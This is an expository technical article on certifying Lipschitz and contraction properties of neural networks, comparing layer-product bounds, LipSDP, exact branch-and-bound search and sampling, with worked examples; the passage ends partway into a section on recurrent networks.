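# Certifying Lipschitz and contraction properties of learned systems by analysis and by measurement

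## What Lipschitz constants and contraction are, and how a bound can be known

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves. If a function has the constant 3, any two inputs in its domain that lie 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. For a function of one variable, the constant is the steepest slope the function reaches, so the line $2x$ has constant 2 and the wave $\sin x$ has constant 1. A contraction is a map from a space to itself whose constant is below one. Each application brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor, so repeated application draws different starting points together.

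Researchers want such numbers for learned systems, which are functions whose parameters, or weights, an algorithm has fitted to data, and above all for neural networks. In classification, they guarantee robustness to perturbed inputs. For example, if the winning class scores 2 points more than the runner-up, and the difference between the two scores has constant 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can reverse their order. In control, contraction means that a disturbed system returns to the course it would otherwise have followed. For any procedure that applies one step repeatedly, a constant below one guarantees convergence. Because training sets a network's weights, nobody knows its constant in advance.

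### The inequality and its norms

Let $f$ be a function on a set $K$ of inputs. Its Lipschitz constant on $K$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_q \le L\,\|x-y\|_p \quad\text{for all } x,y \text{ in } K.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring length. With $p=2$ it is ordinary Euclidean length, with $p=1$ the sum of the absolute coordinates, and with $p=\infty$ the largest absolute coordinate. The input and output may have different norms. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes this as non-standard in mathematics but useful for robustness. A Lipschitz bound is any number provably at least as large as $L$. A bound far above $L$ is still valid but is called conservative.

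For a linear map $x \mapsto Ax$ the constant is the operator norm of the matrix $A$, the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector in one step. When both lengths are Euclidean, this is the spectral norm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a small example of how much the choice of norm matters:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1 & 9\\ 0 & 10\end{bmatrix}.$$

In the maximum norm the constant is 10, reached at the input $(1,1)$, which $A$ sends to $(10,10)$. In the Euclidean norm it is 13.47. In the sum norm it is 19, because $A$ sends $(0,1)$ to $(9,10)$ and no input of norm 1 has a larger output. The matrix comes from a two-state decision problem in which future rewards count for 0.9 of present ones. The textbook constant for such problems is $1/(1-0.9)=10$, which is correct in the maximum norm but too small in the Euclidean norm.

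The gap between Lipschitz constants in different norms widens with input dimension. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied very wide networks with random weights, no bias terms and one output. With high probability, the constant grows like $\sqrt{d}$ in the number of inputs $d$ when input distance is Euclidean, and like $d$ in the maximum norm, with the same slowly growing factor for depth in both. For 10,000 inputs, these rates give 100 and 10,000, up to fixed factors. Images can have that many inputs, so a Lipschitz constant for an image network is almost meaningless unless the norm is stated.

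### From slopes to the constant

Derivatives offer a second route to $L$. The Jacobian of $f$ at a point is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and it is the linear map that best imitates $f$ close to that point. Its operator norm is the greatest stretch that $f$ applies to very small steps from there. On a convex set with some interior,

$$L=\sup_{x}\|J_f(x)\|_{p\to q},$$

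the supremum of that norm over the set.

For a smooth $f$, this equality follows from two inequalities. The supremum is at most $L$ because the norm of the Jacobian at a point is a limit of ratios of output change to input change over shorter and shorter steps, and none of those ratios exceeds $L$. $L$ is at most the supremum because each short piece of the straight line from $x$ to $y$ moves the output by at most the supremum times the length of the piece, and adding up the pieces bounds the total change by the supremum times the distance from $x$ to $y$.

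The walk must stay inside the set, and convexity guarantees that it does. Suppose a function equals 0 on the open interval from 0 to 1 and 1 on the open interval from 1.1 to 2. Its slope is zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 10, because points on either side of the gap can be only slightly more than 0.1 apart while their outputs differ by 1. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, state the equality for any open set, which this example contradicts. Their algorithm works on polytopes, which are usually defined as convex, so omitting the convexity condition seems to do little harm there.

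Most networks in this literature are also not differentiable everywhere, because they apply the ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$, to every coordinate between their linear layers. The result is a surface of flat facets with no Jacobian along the creases. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a derivative everywhere outside a set of zero volume, and Dirksen and colleagues prove that the supremum of the Jacobian norm over the points with a derivative is still the Lipschitz constant. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents an algorithm for the exact constant, explains why the creases cannot raise this supremum. The standard substitute for a Jacobian at a crease, Clarke's generalized Jacobian, consists of all weighted averages of the Jacobians on the adjoining facets, and the norm of an average is never larger than the largest norm among the Jacobians averaged.

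Software can still compute the wrong slope at a crease. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the machine-learning library PyTorch takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0, and so computes 2 at $x=0$. Dirksen and colleagues write the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the same convention then gives a slope of 0 there. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) warns that multiplying derivatives that are each right almost everywhere can give 0 for a composed function that is not constant, since the inner function may send a whole region onto a crease of the outer one.

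Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for almost every choice of weights, the chain rule returns only members of the generalized Jacobian, whichever permitted slope it uses at zero. This result may not cover a particular trained network, because trained weights are not drawn at random, and pruning or rounding can give them the exceptional values that the theorem excludes.

### Series, parallel, global, local

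Two rules bound the Lipschitz constant of a network using the constants of its parts. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then the composition $g\circ f$ has constant at most $L_gL_f$, and the sum $f+g$ has constant at most $L_f+L_g$. For matrices, the first rule is the inequality $\|AB\|\le\|A\|\,\|B\|$.

For an ordinary layered network, the series rule gives the oldest bound and the one that takes the least computation. This bound is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices and the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). The ReLU has constant 1, so it does not change the product. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers gave a constant of 1 for both the sigmoid and the softmax, whose true Euclidean constants are $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$. These errors made the bounds looser but still valid.

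Both rules give upper bounds that can be loose. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and deletes the second, and the next layer deletes the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 3. The composite sends every input to zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product rule gives a bound of 9. The second layer deletes the only coordinate the first one keeps, and the product rule doesn't account for this because it uses only the constant of each layer.

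The parallel rule cannot show that a residual block is a contraction. These blocks, which make up many modern networks, compute $x+\phi(x)$, the input plus a correction. The rule bounds the block's Lipschitz constant by $1+L_\phi$, which is never below one. For example, if $\phi(x)=-x/2$, the block computes $x/2$, a contraction with constant one half, but the rule gives 1.5. For ten blocks with $L_\phi=0.9$, multiplying the bounds gives $1.9^{10}$, about 613, regardless of the network's actual constant. Proving that a residual network contracts therefore requires more information than the Lipschitz constants of its parts.

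A Lipschitz constant is global if it holds for all inputs, and local if it holds only in a stated region or around one input. The function $x^2$ has no global constant, since its slope grows without limit, but on $[-1,1]$ its constant is 2. The global constant of $\cos x$ is 1, so it is not a contraction on the whole real line, because a contraction needs a constant below 1. The course text *Solving Equations by Fixed Point Iteration (of Contraction Mappings)* works out that on $[-1,1]$ the constant falls to $\sin 1$, about 0.841. Since cosine also maps that interval into itself, it is a contraction there. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) points out that a network's global constant has to cover pairs of inputs very far apart, and so may tell us little about behaviour near any one input. A local constant can be more informative,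 but using one requires showing that the inputs in use stay in the region.

### Repetition and the Banach theorem

Once a map feeds its output back into itself, one-step stretch and long-run growth come apart. The spectral radius of a square matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue, and it sets the rate of growth or decay under many repetitions. It is never larger than the operator norm, in any norm, but it can be much smaller. Consider

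$$B=\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix $B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so every starting vector converges to zero under repeated multiplication by $B$. But the vector $(0,1)$ roughly doubles in length at the first step before it shrinks, going to $(2,\,0.5)$, $(2,\,0.25)$, $(1.5,\,0.125)$ and then $(1,\,0.0625)$. The Euclidean operator norm of $B$ is about 2.12, above 1, so $B$ is not a contraction in that norm.

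$B$ is a contraction in a different norm, the weighted maximum norm that measures a vector by the larger of $|x_1|$ and $8|x_2|$. Its constant in this norm is $0.5+2/8=0.75$. A claim that a map contracts must therefore specify the metric, and much of the work is finding one that works. According to *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024), finding such a norm for linear maps with a constant offset is a linear program for weighted maximum norms and a semidefinite program for weighted Euclidean norms, both standard types of optimization problem. Control theorists also let the metric vary with the state of the system. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) surveys this approach.

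Let $X$ be a non-empty complete metric space, meaning one with no missing limit points, and let $T$ map $X$ into itself with a Lipschitz constant $K<1$. Then $T$ has exactly one fixed point, a point $x^*$ with $T(x^*)=x^*$, and repeated application of $T$ from any starting point converges to $x^*$. Stefan Banach proved this theorem in his 1920 doctoral thesis and published it in 1922, according to Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*. The space $\mathbb{R}^n$ and its closed subsets are complete under every norm.

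The function $f(x)=x/2+1$ has Lipschitz constant $K=\tfrac12$, because $|f(x)-f(y)|=\tfrac12|x-y|$ for any two numbers $x$ and $y$. Solving $x=x/2+1$ gives the fixed point 2. Iterating $f$ from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on.

In practice one does not know the fixed point and wants to judge how near it is. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, NTNU's *Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and Applications*, give the bound that the last step provides:

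$$d(x_m,x^*)\le\frac{K}{1-K}\,d(x_{m-1},x_m).$$

Here $d$ is the distance. The bound holds because the remaining steps are at most $K$, $K^2$, $K^3$, ... times the last one, and these factors sum to $K/(1-K)$. In the example this sum is 1. The third step went from 1.5 to 1.75, so the error at 1.75 is at most 0.25, which equals the actual error.

The factor grows steeply as $K$ approaches 1, from 9 at $K=0.9$ to 99 at $K=0.99$. Someone who takes $K$ to be 0.9 when it is 0.99 will understate the possible error by a factor of 11, and will take a small last step as a sign of convergence when the iteration may only be moving slowly.

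Course notes from the University of Queensland give a more typical, nonlinear example. The function $(x^3+x^2+1)/7$ maps the interval $[0,1]$ into itself with constant $\tfrac57$, so the theorem bounds the remaining error by 2.5 times the length of the last step. Starting from 0, two steps lead to about 0.14619. The second step has length 0.00333, which gives a bound of 0.0083, but the actual error is about 0.00018, some 47 times smaller. The bound is loose because $\tfrac57$ is the largest slope on the interval, reached only at $x=1$, while the slope near the fixed point is about 0.05.

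The theorem can fail if any of its assumptions is dropped, and the map $x/2+1$ shows this for two of them. On the interval $[0,1]$ its constant is still one half, but it sends 1 to 1.5, outside the interval, and has no fixed point inside. On the numbers from 0 up to but excluding 2, the map stays within its domain, but the iteration converges to 2, which is not in the domain. The constant must also be less than 1. NTNU's examples are $x+1$, which has $K=1$ and no fixed point, and $x$, which has $K=1$ and infinitely many. Another example is $x+1/x$ on the numbers from 1 upward, which has no fixed point and whose iterates grow without bound. It brings every pair of distinct points strictly closer together, so the ratio of their new distance to their old one would be below 1 in every measurement. But that ratio approaches 1 for large $x$, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

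### "At most" and "at least"

Measuring some pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because an upper bound $L$ must hold for every pair in the domain, and there are usually infinitely many. If two inputs 0.1 apart have outputs 0.5 apart, the constant is at least 5, and measuring more pairs can only raise that lower bound. The norm of the Jacobian at one point is also only a lower bound. The largest ratio or Jacobian norm found by sampling or search is an empirical lower bound.

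A single pair can therefore refute a claim of contraction in a given metric, and no finite number of pairs can establish one without some further assumption about the function. How badly samples can mislead is easy to see with a network of two ReLU units,

$$100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501).$$

Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat except on a stretch of width 0.001, where its slope is 100. If we compute the slope at 1,000 random points, there is about a 37 percent chance that all of them miss the steep stretch, which gives an estimated Lipschitz constant of zero instead of 100. More samples fix this in one dimension. In a hundred dimensions, a cube with half the side length of the domain fills about one part in $10^{30}$ of it, so random samples will almost certainly miss a steep region of that size.

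A Lipschitz bound on the slope itself would limit how much the slope can change between sampled points, but that bound would also have to be proved, which is the same problem one derivative higher.

### Four grades of evidence

The strongest approach is to design the layer so that every setting of its weights satisfies the bound. A matrix $W$ with $W^\top W=I$ preserves Euclidean length, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to obtain such matrices. One is the Cayley transform, which turns any skew-symmetric matrix $S$ (one with $S^\top=-S$) into the orthogonal matrix $(I+\tfrac12S)(I-\tfrac12S)^{-1}$. Training adjusts $S$ freely, and in exact arithmetic the layer's constant stays at 1. Some constructions, such as Björck's method, reach an orthogonal matrix only in the limit of repeated corrections. After finitely many corrections, the matrix is in general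 only nearly orthogonal.

Failing that, one can train first and compute a bound from the finished weights. If the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies something false, its output is a certificate, a checkable result that, given its assumptions, proves the property for every input in the stated domain. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming to compute an upper bound on the Euclidean constant. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact constant for the sum and maximum norms, but its running time can grow exponentially, as expected for a problem that is NP-hard in general. A computed bound can also be weaker than a certificate. The spectral norm of a large matrix is usually estimated by power iteration, which multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose until the direction settles. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a product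 of such estimates is not strictly an upper bound unless something is added to cover the remaining error.

A statistical guarantee limits how often a bound is likely to fail, rather than showing that it holds for every input. If 1,000 pairs drawn independently from some distribution all satisfy a proposed bound, then with 95 percent confidence at most 0.3 percent of pairs from that distribution violate it. If a larger share did, the chance of drawing 1,000 pairs with no violations would be less than 5 percent. The guarantee is rigorous, but it does not limit how severe the violations are, and it no longer applies when the inputs come from a different distribution, as they do when an adversary picks them. The randomness may also be in the weights. The results of Dirksen and colleagues hold with high probability over random initial weights, so they describe networks before training.

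Plain measurement has no such theorem behind it, so an observed maximum is a sound lower bound but only an estimate of the upper bound. This is also true of more refined procedures such as the CLEVER score, which samples slopes around an input and fits a curve to the largest ones to estimate their upper limit. Measurement is still useful because it needs no access to the weights and works on systems far too large for the other methods. A maximum ratio of 0.8 over many thousands of pairs is good evidence about similar pairs, but relying on it for other pairs requires knowledge of how the system will be used.

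## Exact, relaxed and sampled Lipschitz constants of a small ReLU network

The absolute value function is also a very small neural network. Two neurons receive the input $x$, one computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output layer adds the results:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The slope is $-1$ to the left of zero and $1$ to the right, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. We can read this off the graph here, but we can't draw the graph of a large network, so a method has to work from the weights. The main methods give different results even on this network, which is small enough to work through by hand. Lengths are Euclidean unless another norm is named.

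### The layer product

The two weight matrices are

$$W_0=\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$ and the ReLU has constant 1, so the product rule gives a bound of 2, twice the true constant.

Each factor is correct for its own layer. If $x$ rises by 0.1, the inputs of the two neurons change by $0.1$ and $-0.1$, a vector of length 0.141. The output layer stretches by $\sqrt2$ when both neurons' outputs change by the same amount. But on either side of zero, only one neuron is active and the other stays at zero, so the change that reaches the output layer has length 0.1, and the output layer preserves that length. The product counts a contribution from both neurons in both layers.

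The product also depends on how the network is written. For any positive $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so $|x|$ can also be written as $1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x/1000)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which has a product of about 1,000. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large products. They also tighten the bound by searching for the rescaling with the smallest product. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a much more computationally demanding method described below, reached 17.88 in almost five minutes. Rescaling cannot improve the bound for $|x|$, because 2 is already the smallest product.

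This looseness matters when training constrains the layer product. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) cites a result by Huster and colleagues that a ReLU network cannot learn $|x|$ if training keeps its layer product below 2, even though $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1. Splittgerber also trained ReLU networks on data from $|x|$ without any constraint, from 20 random starts. Their true Lipschitz constants averaged 1.15, and their layer products averaged 3.12.

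Sorting the two hidden entries instead of applying the ReLU removes the problem. Sorting turns $(x,-x)$ into $(-|x|,|x|)$, and output weights of $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ then give $|x|$. Sorting has Lipschitz constant 1, and the layer norms are $\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the product is 1.

### SeqLip and the activation patterns

Every ReLU has slope 0 or 1 except where its input is zero. Apart from those points, the Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer is therefore $W_1DW_0$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which neurons are active. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, based the method SeqLip on this fact. SeqLip searches for the activation pattern that gives the largest Jacobian norm, whereas the product rule multiplies the norms of $W_1$ and $W_0$.

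The slope of the $|x|$ network is $s_1-s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the ReLU slopes at its two neurons. Of the four activation patterns, two give 0, one gives 1 and one gives $-1$. The largest absolute value is 1, which is the correct Lipschitz constant.

A network with $n$ hidden neurons has $2^n$ patterns, and SeqLip avoids searching them all jointly. It factors each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation, and divides the stretch of each inner matrix between the hidden layers on either side. It then maximises over the patterns of each hidden layer separately and multiplies the maxima. A layer of 40 neurons still has about $10^{12}$ patterns, so Virmaux and Scaman used a greedy search for wide layers. This search can miss the maximum, so its result is not a proved upper bound.

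SeqLip also considers patterns that no input produces. For $|x|$ this did no harm, because the contributions of the two neurons cancel when both are active. Now change one sign in the output layer:

$$x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The slope formula becomes $s_1+s_2$, which would be 2 if both neurons were active at once. They never are, so the true constant is 1, but SeqLip gives 2.

### LipSDP: slope constraints in one matrix inequality

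Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The product rule uses only the fact that the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out that this ignores the fact that the ReLU's slope is never negative, whereas LipSDP uses both the lower bound of 0 and the upper bound of 1 on the slope.

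Take two inputs that differ by $d$. Let $u_i$ be the resulting difference in what neuron $i$ receives and $v_i$ the difference in what it puts out. Since the slope lies between 0 and 1, $v_i$ lies between 0 and $u_i$, and therefore

$$v_i(u_i-v_i)\ge 0.$$

The aim is to show that the output difference $W_1v$ is never longer than $L$ times $d$. LipSDP looks for multipliers $t_i\ge0$ such that

$$\|W_1v\|^2-L^2\|d\|^2+2\sum_i t_i\,v_i(u_i-v_i)\le 0$$

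for every $d$ and every $v$, whether or not the network can produce them. For differences that the network does produce, the sum is at least zero, so the first two terms together are at most zero, and $L$ is a valid bound.

Because $u=W_0d$, the left side is a quadratic expression in $d$ and $v$. Requiring it never to be positive is the same as requiring one symmetric matrix to have no positive eigenvalue. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, write the condition in a form that reduces to

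$$\begin{bmatrix}-L^2I & W_0^\top T\\ TW_0 & -2T+W_1^\top W_1\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0,$$

where $T$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. $L^2$ and the multipliers enter linearly, so finding the smallest $L^2$ is a semidefinite program.

In the $|x|$ network the neurons receive $d$ and $-d$. With $L=1$ and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side of the inequality is

$$(v_1+v_2)^2-d^2+2v_1(d-v_1)+2v_2(-d-v_2)=-(d-v_1+v_2)^2,$$

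which is never positive. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 1, and no valid bound is lower. Anyone who multiplies out the squares can confirm this without trusting the solver that found the multipliers. For a large network the check is one eigenvalue computation, though rounding errors then need separate treatment.

For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, LipSDP gives 2, no better than the layer product. If the input changes by $d$ and both neurons have slope 1, then $v_1=d$ and $v_2=-d$, every slope constraint holds, and the output changes by $2d$. A method that uses only a slope range for each neuron's activation cannot exclude this case. LipSDP cannot represent the fact that the two neurons are never active at the same time, and it is exact on $|x|$ because of the signs of the weights.

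The biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights, do not appear in the matrix. The steep network in the previous section was $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501)$. Its layer product is 200, and LipSDP gives the true constant, 100. Changing 0.501 to 0.5 makes the two terms cancel, so the function is zero everywhere, but LipSDP still gives 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that the gap can be much larger by constructing networks with $d$ hidden neurons whose true constant goes from zero to order $d$ when only the biases change. A method that does not use the biases must cover the worst case over all of them, and in deep networks the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

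### Exact computation by branch and bound

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm among them. Exact methods find that maximum without visiting every region. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, assigns each neuron a binary variable and uses an integer-programming solver for the search. LipBaB runs its own search and covers all the usual norms. ExLipBaB extends LipBaB to any piecewise-linear activation, including sorting and the maximum.

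ExLipBaB starts with the whole input region and finds which ReLUs could be either active or inactive there. It gives each of these ReLUs the slope interval from 0 to 1 and multiplies through the layers using interval arithmetic, which gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The norm of the matrix formed from the largest absolute value in each range is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant over the region.

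Next it takes the region with the largest upper bound and splits it in two where an undecided neuron switches on, choosing that neuron from the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear on the region, so the cut is flat and both parts are again polyhedra. Fixing one neuron often fixes others, and the algorithm checks for this. Once a region has no undecided neurons left, its constant is a single matrix norm, which is also a lower bound for the whole network. The algorithm discards any region whose upper bound is no higher than the best lower bound. When the highest upper bound equals the best lower bound, that value is the exact constant. If the user stops the search early, both bounds are still valid.

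For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the interval step gives slopes from 0 to 2, so the search begins with an upper bound of 2. It then splits the line at zero. To the right, only the neuron for $x$ is active, and the slope is 1. To the left, only the neuron for $-x$ is active, and the slope is again 1. The search ends with the correct constant after one split, because the split excludes the pattern with both neurons active.

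### What the hardness results rule out

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and Jordan and Dimakis showed that good approximations are also hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for the sum, Euclidean and maximum norms, exact computation is NP-hard for networks with at least two layers (one hidden layer), and approximation is NP-hard for networks with at least three.

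Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can compute the exact constant of every ReLU network in time polynomial in the network's size. A fast method that is guaranteed to come close on every network of three or more layers is also unlikely to exist. The layer product and LipSDP are compatible with these theorems because they guarantee only an upper bound, not how close that bound is to the exact constant.

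The theorems concern the worst case over all networks, so they don't imply that the exact Lipschitz constant of any particular network is hard to compute. With one input and one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, the graph has at most $n+1$ straight pieces, and checking the slope of each gives the exact constant. With $d$ inputs the number of pieces can grow like $n^d$, so this method quickly becomes impractical as $d$ increases. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can keep the exponent of $n$ in its running time fixed as $d$ grows.

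A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no negative output weights is convex. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) treats the Lipschitz constant of such a network as the largest norm of any point in a zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments. For $|x|$, the segments run from 0 to 1 and from 0 to $-1$. Their sum is the interval from $-1$ to $1$, whose farthest point from zero is at distance 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

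### A network that predicts wine quality

Splittgerber compared the methods on a network that predicts a wine's quality score from eleven measurements. It has two hidden layers of 12 ReLUs each, so there are about 17 million conceivable activation patterns. The constants are global. The table lists his figures alongside those for the two-neuron networks.

| Method | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | Wine network | Status |
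|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 2 | 2 | 5.86 | upper bound |
| Interval bound before any split | 1 | 2 | 4.78 | upper bound |
| LipSDP, neuron variant | 1 | 2 | 1.84 | upper bound |
| ExLipBaB | 1 | 1 | 1.74 | exact |
| Largest sampled slope | 1 | 1 | 1.677 | lower bound |
| LipSDP, network variant | 1 | 2 | 1.30 | not a valid bound |

The layer product is more than three times the exact constant, and LipSDP's bound of 1.84 is about 6 percent above it. ExLipBaB took 37 seconds to find the exact constant, and LipSDP took 27 seconds to compute its bound.

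The sampled figure is the largest Jacobian norm on a grid of 5 million points. In eleven dimensions, that grid has only about four values per input, but the sampled figure came within 4 percent of the exact constant in under three seconds. The grid's lower bound and LipSDP's upper bound together place the constant between 1.677 and 1.84 without an exact search. But the grid alone is not enough to determine how close the sampled figure is to the exact constant, and later methods that estimate the maximum statistically from such samples have the same problem.

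Exact search becomes slow soon after this size. ExLipBaB took almost eleven hours on a ReLU network with 44 hidden neurons, trained on bicycle-rental data, and had not finished after 24 hours on a sorting network of the same shape. The search is much faster over a smaller input region. On a wine network with two hidden layers of 24 sorting neurons, computing the global constant of 4.23 took about six minutes, while computing the local constant of 3.32, with every input restricted to the range from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, took five seconds.

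### The LipSDP variant that was wrong

The wine results include two figures for LipSDP. Splittgerber's asterisk marks 1.84 as coming from the neuron variant, which has one multiplier per neuron. The network variant gave 1.30, which cannot be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant because it is below the slope of 1.677 that he had measured at an actual input.

Fazlyab and colleagues had proposed three variants. The cheapest has one multiplier per layer and the neuron variant has one per neuron. The network variant was meant to be the most accurate, and adds a constraint for every pair of neurons. In the notation used above, the extra constraint is

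$$(v_1-v_2)\big((u_1-u_2)-(v_1-v_2)\big)\ge0.$$

The condition is that if neuron 1's input changes by more than neuron 2's, neuron 1's output must change by at least as much as neuron 2's. A lemma in the 2019 paper asserted that this holds for any activation with limited slope.

Pauli and colleagues showed that it doesn't. Let neuron 1's input rise from $-1.5$ to $0$, and neuron 2's from $0$ to $1$. Neuron 1's input has changed by more, but its ReLU output stays at zero while neuron 2's output rises by 1. Here $u_1-u_2=0.5$ and $v_1-v_2=-1$, so the left side of the constraint is $-1.5$. (Pauli and colleagues evaluate twice this expression and print $-2$, where the correct value is $-3$. Only the sign matters to the argument.)

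They also gave a complete network on which the variant fails:

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5.$$

Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ the function closely follows a cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same change in input, so a multiplier on the pair constraint cancels every term that links the input to the hidden layer. The matrix condition then holds for every positive $L$, so the variant would certify that the function is practically constant.

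The fix is to make $T$ diagonal again, which removes the coupling between neurons. Later statements of the theorem do this. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) gives LipSDP with a diagonal matrix and notes the difference from the original. However, the faulty variant is still in use. Splittgerber ran the original software and presumably chose the network variant because it was supposed to be the most accurate. He noticed that 1.30 was implausible but did not connect it with the counterexample, which probably explains it. On the bicycle-rental network, the variant returned 5,895, which is below the exact constant of 10,802.

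A network of two neurons refuted the original result, which had a proof, a publication at a leading conference and working code. Sampling a few slopes takes little compute and can refute a claimed upper bound, but it can't confirm one. On another of Splittgerber's networks, which predicts the age of abalone, his default gave 11.22, and the exact value is 11.21. Because the theorem behind the default is false, only the exact computation shows that 11.22 is high enough.

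### Deeper networks and ECLipsE

In deep networks, the layer product can be too loose to be useful. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it exceeded tighter estimates by factors from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$. LipSDP gives much tighter bounds, but its matrix covers all layers at once, and its computing time rises steeply with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues split a network of 100 hidden layers into blocks of six and bounded each block separately. Multiplying these bounds reintroduces some of the looseness of the layer product.

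ECLipsE breaks the large matrix condition into a sequence of small ones. It processes the network one layer at a time, passing forward a matrix that summarises how the earlier layers can change a difference between inputs, so its running time grows in proportion to depth. The bound can be somewhat looser than LipSDP's because the method fixes each layer's multipliers before it processes the layers after it.

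*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends this method to a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, it computes each neuron's input at the centre of the ball and uses the bound obtained so far to limit how far that input can move within the ball. If a ReLU's input stays positive throughout the ball, its slope is 1, and the method can use this value instead of the range from 0 to 1. The neuron inputs at the centre depend on the biases, so the local method uses information that LipSDP discards. It also checks whether the solver's answer satisfies the matrix condition, and uses a closed formula when it does not.

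Xu and Sivaranjani compared 13 algorithms on randomly generated ReLU networks, with a limit of ten minutes each. With 40 neurons per layer, SeqLip gave no result even at five layers. LipSDP's neuron variant gave some of the tightest bounds but became slow as layers were added, while the ECLipsE methods scaled well with depth.

They also varied the radius of the ball, on networks of 5, 30 and 60 layers with 128 neurons each. For the 30-layer network, the layer product is $3.07\times10^{10}$, and the norm of the Jacobian at the chosen input is 0.0015. Not all of that gap is looseness, because the product is a bound for all inputs and the Jacobian norm is measured at only one. As the radius of the ball shrinks from 5 to about 0.0003, the local method's certified bound falls by many orders of magnitude until it almost equals the Jacobian norm. The network's global Lipschitz constant remains unknown,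 but it lies between the Jacobian norm and the layer product.

The gain is smaller on a trained network but still matters. For an MNIST classifier trained to have small derivatives, the layer product was 236. Local bounds gave a radius within which no perturbation changes the predicted digit, and this radius was on average 6.14 times as large as the one from the layer product.

### Certified bounds against search in recurrent networks

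When a network is too large for exact computation, one can still compare the results of a certified method and a thorough search. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, did this for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every time step and carry a hidden state from one step to the next. They trained 100 of these networks to predict the water levels in a simulated three-tank system.

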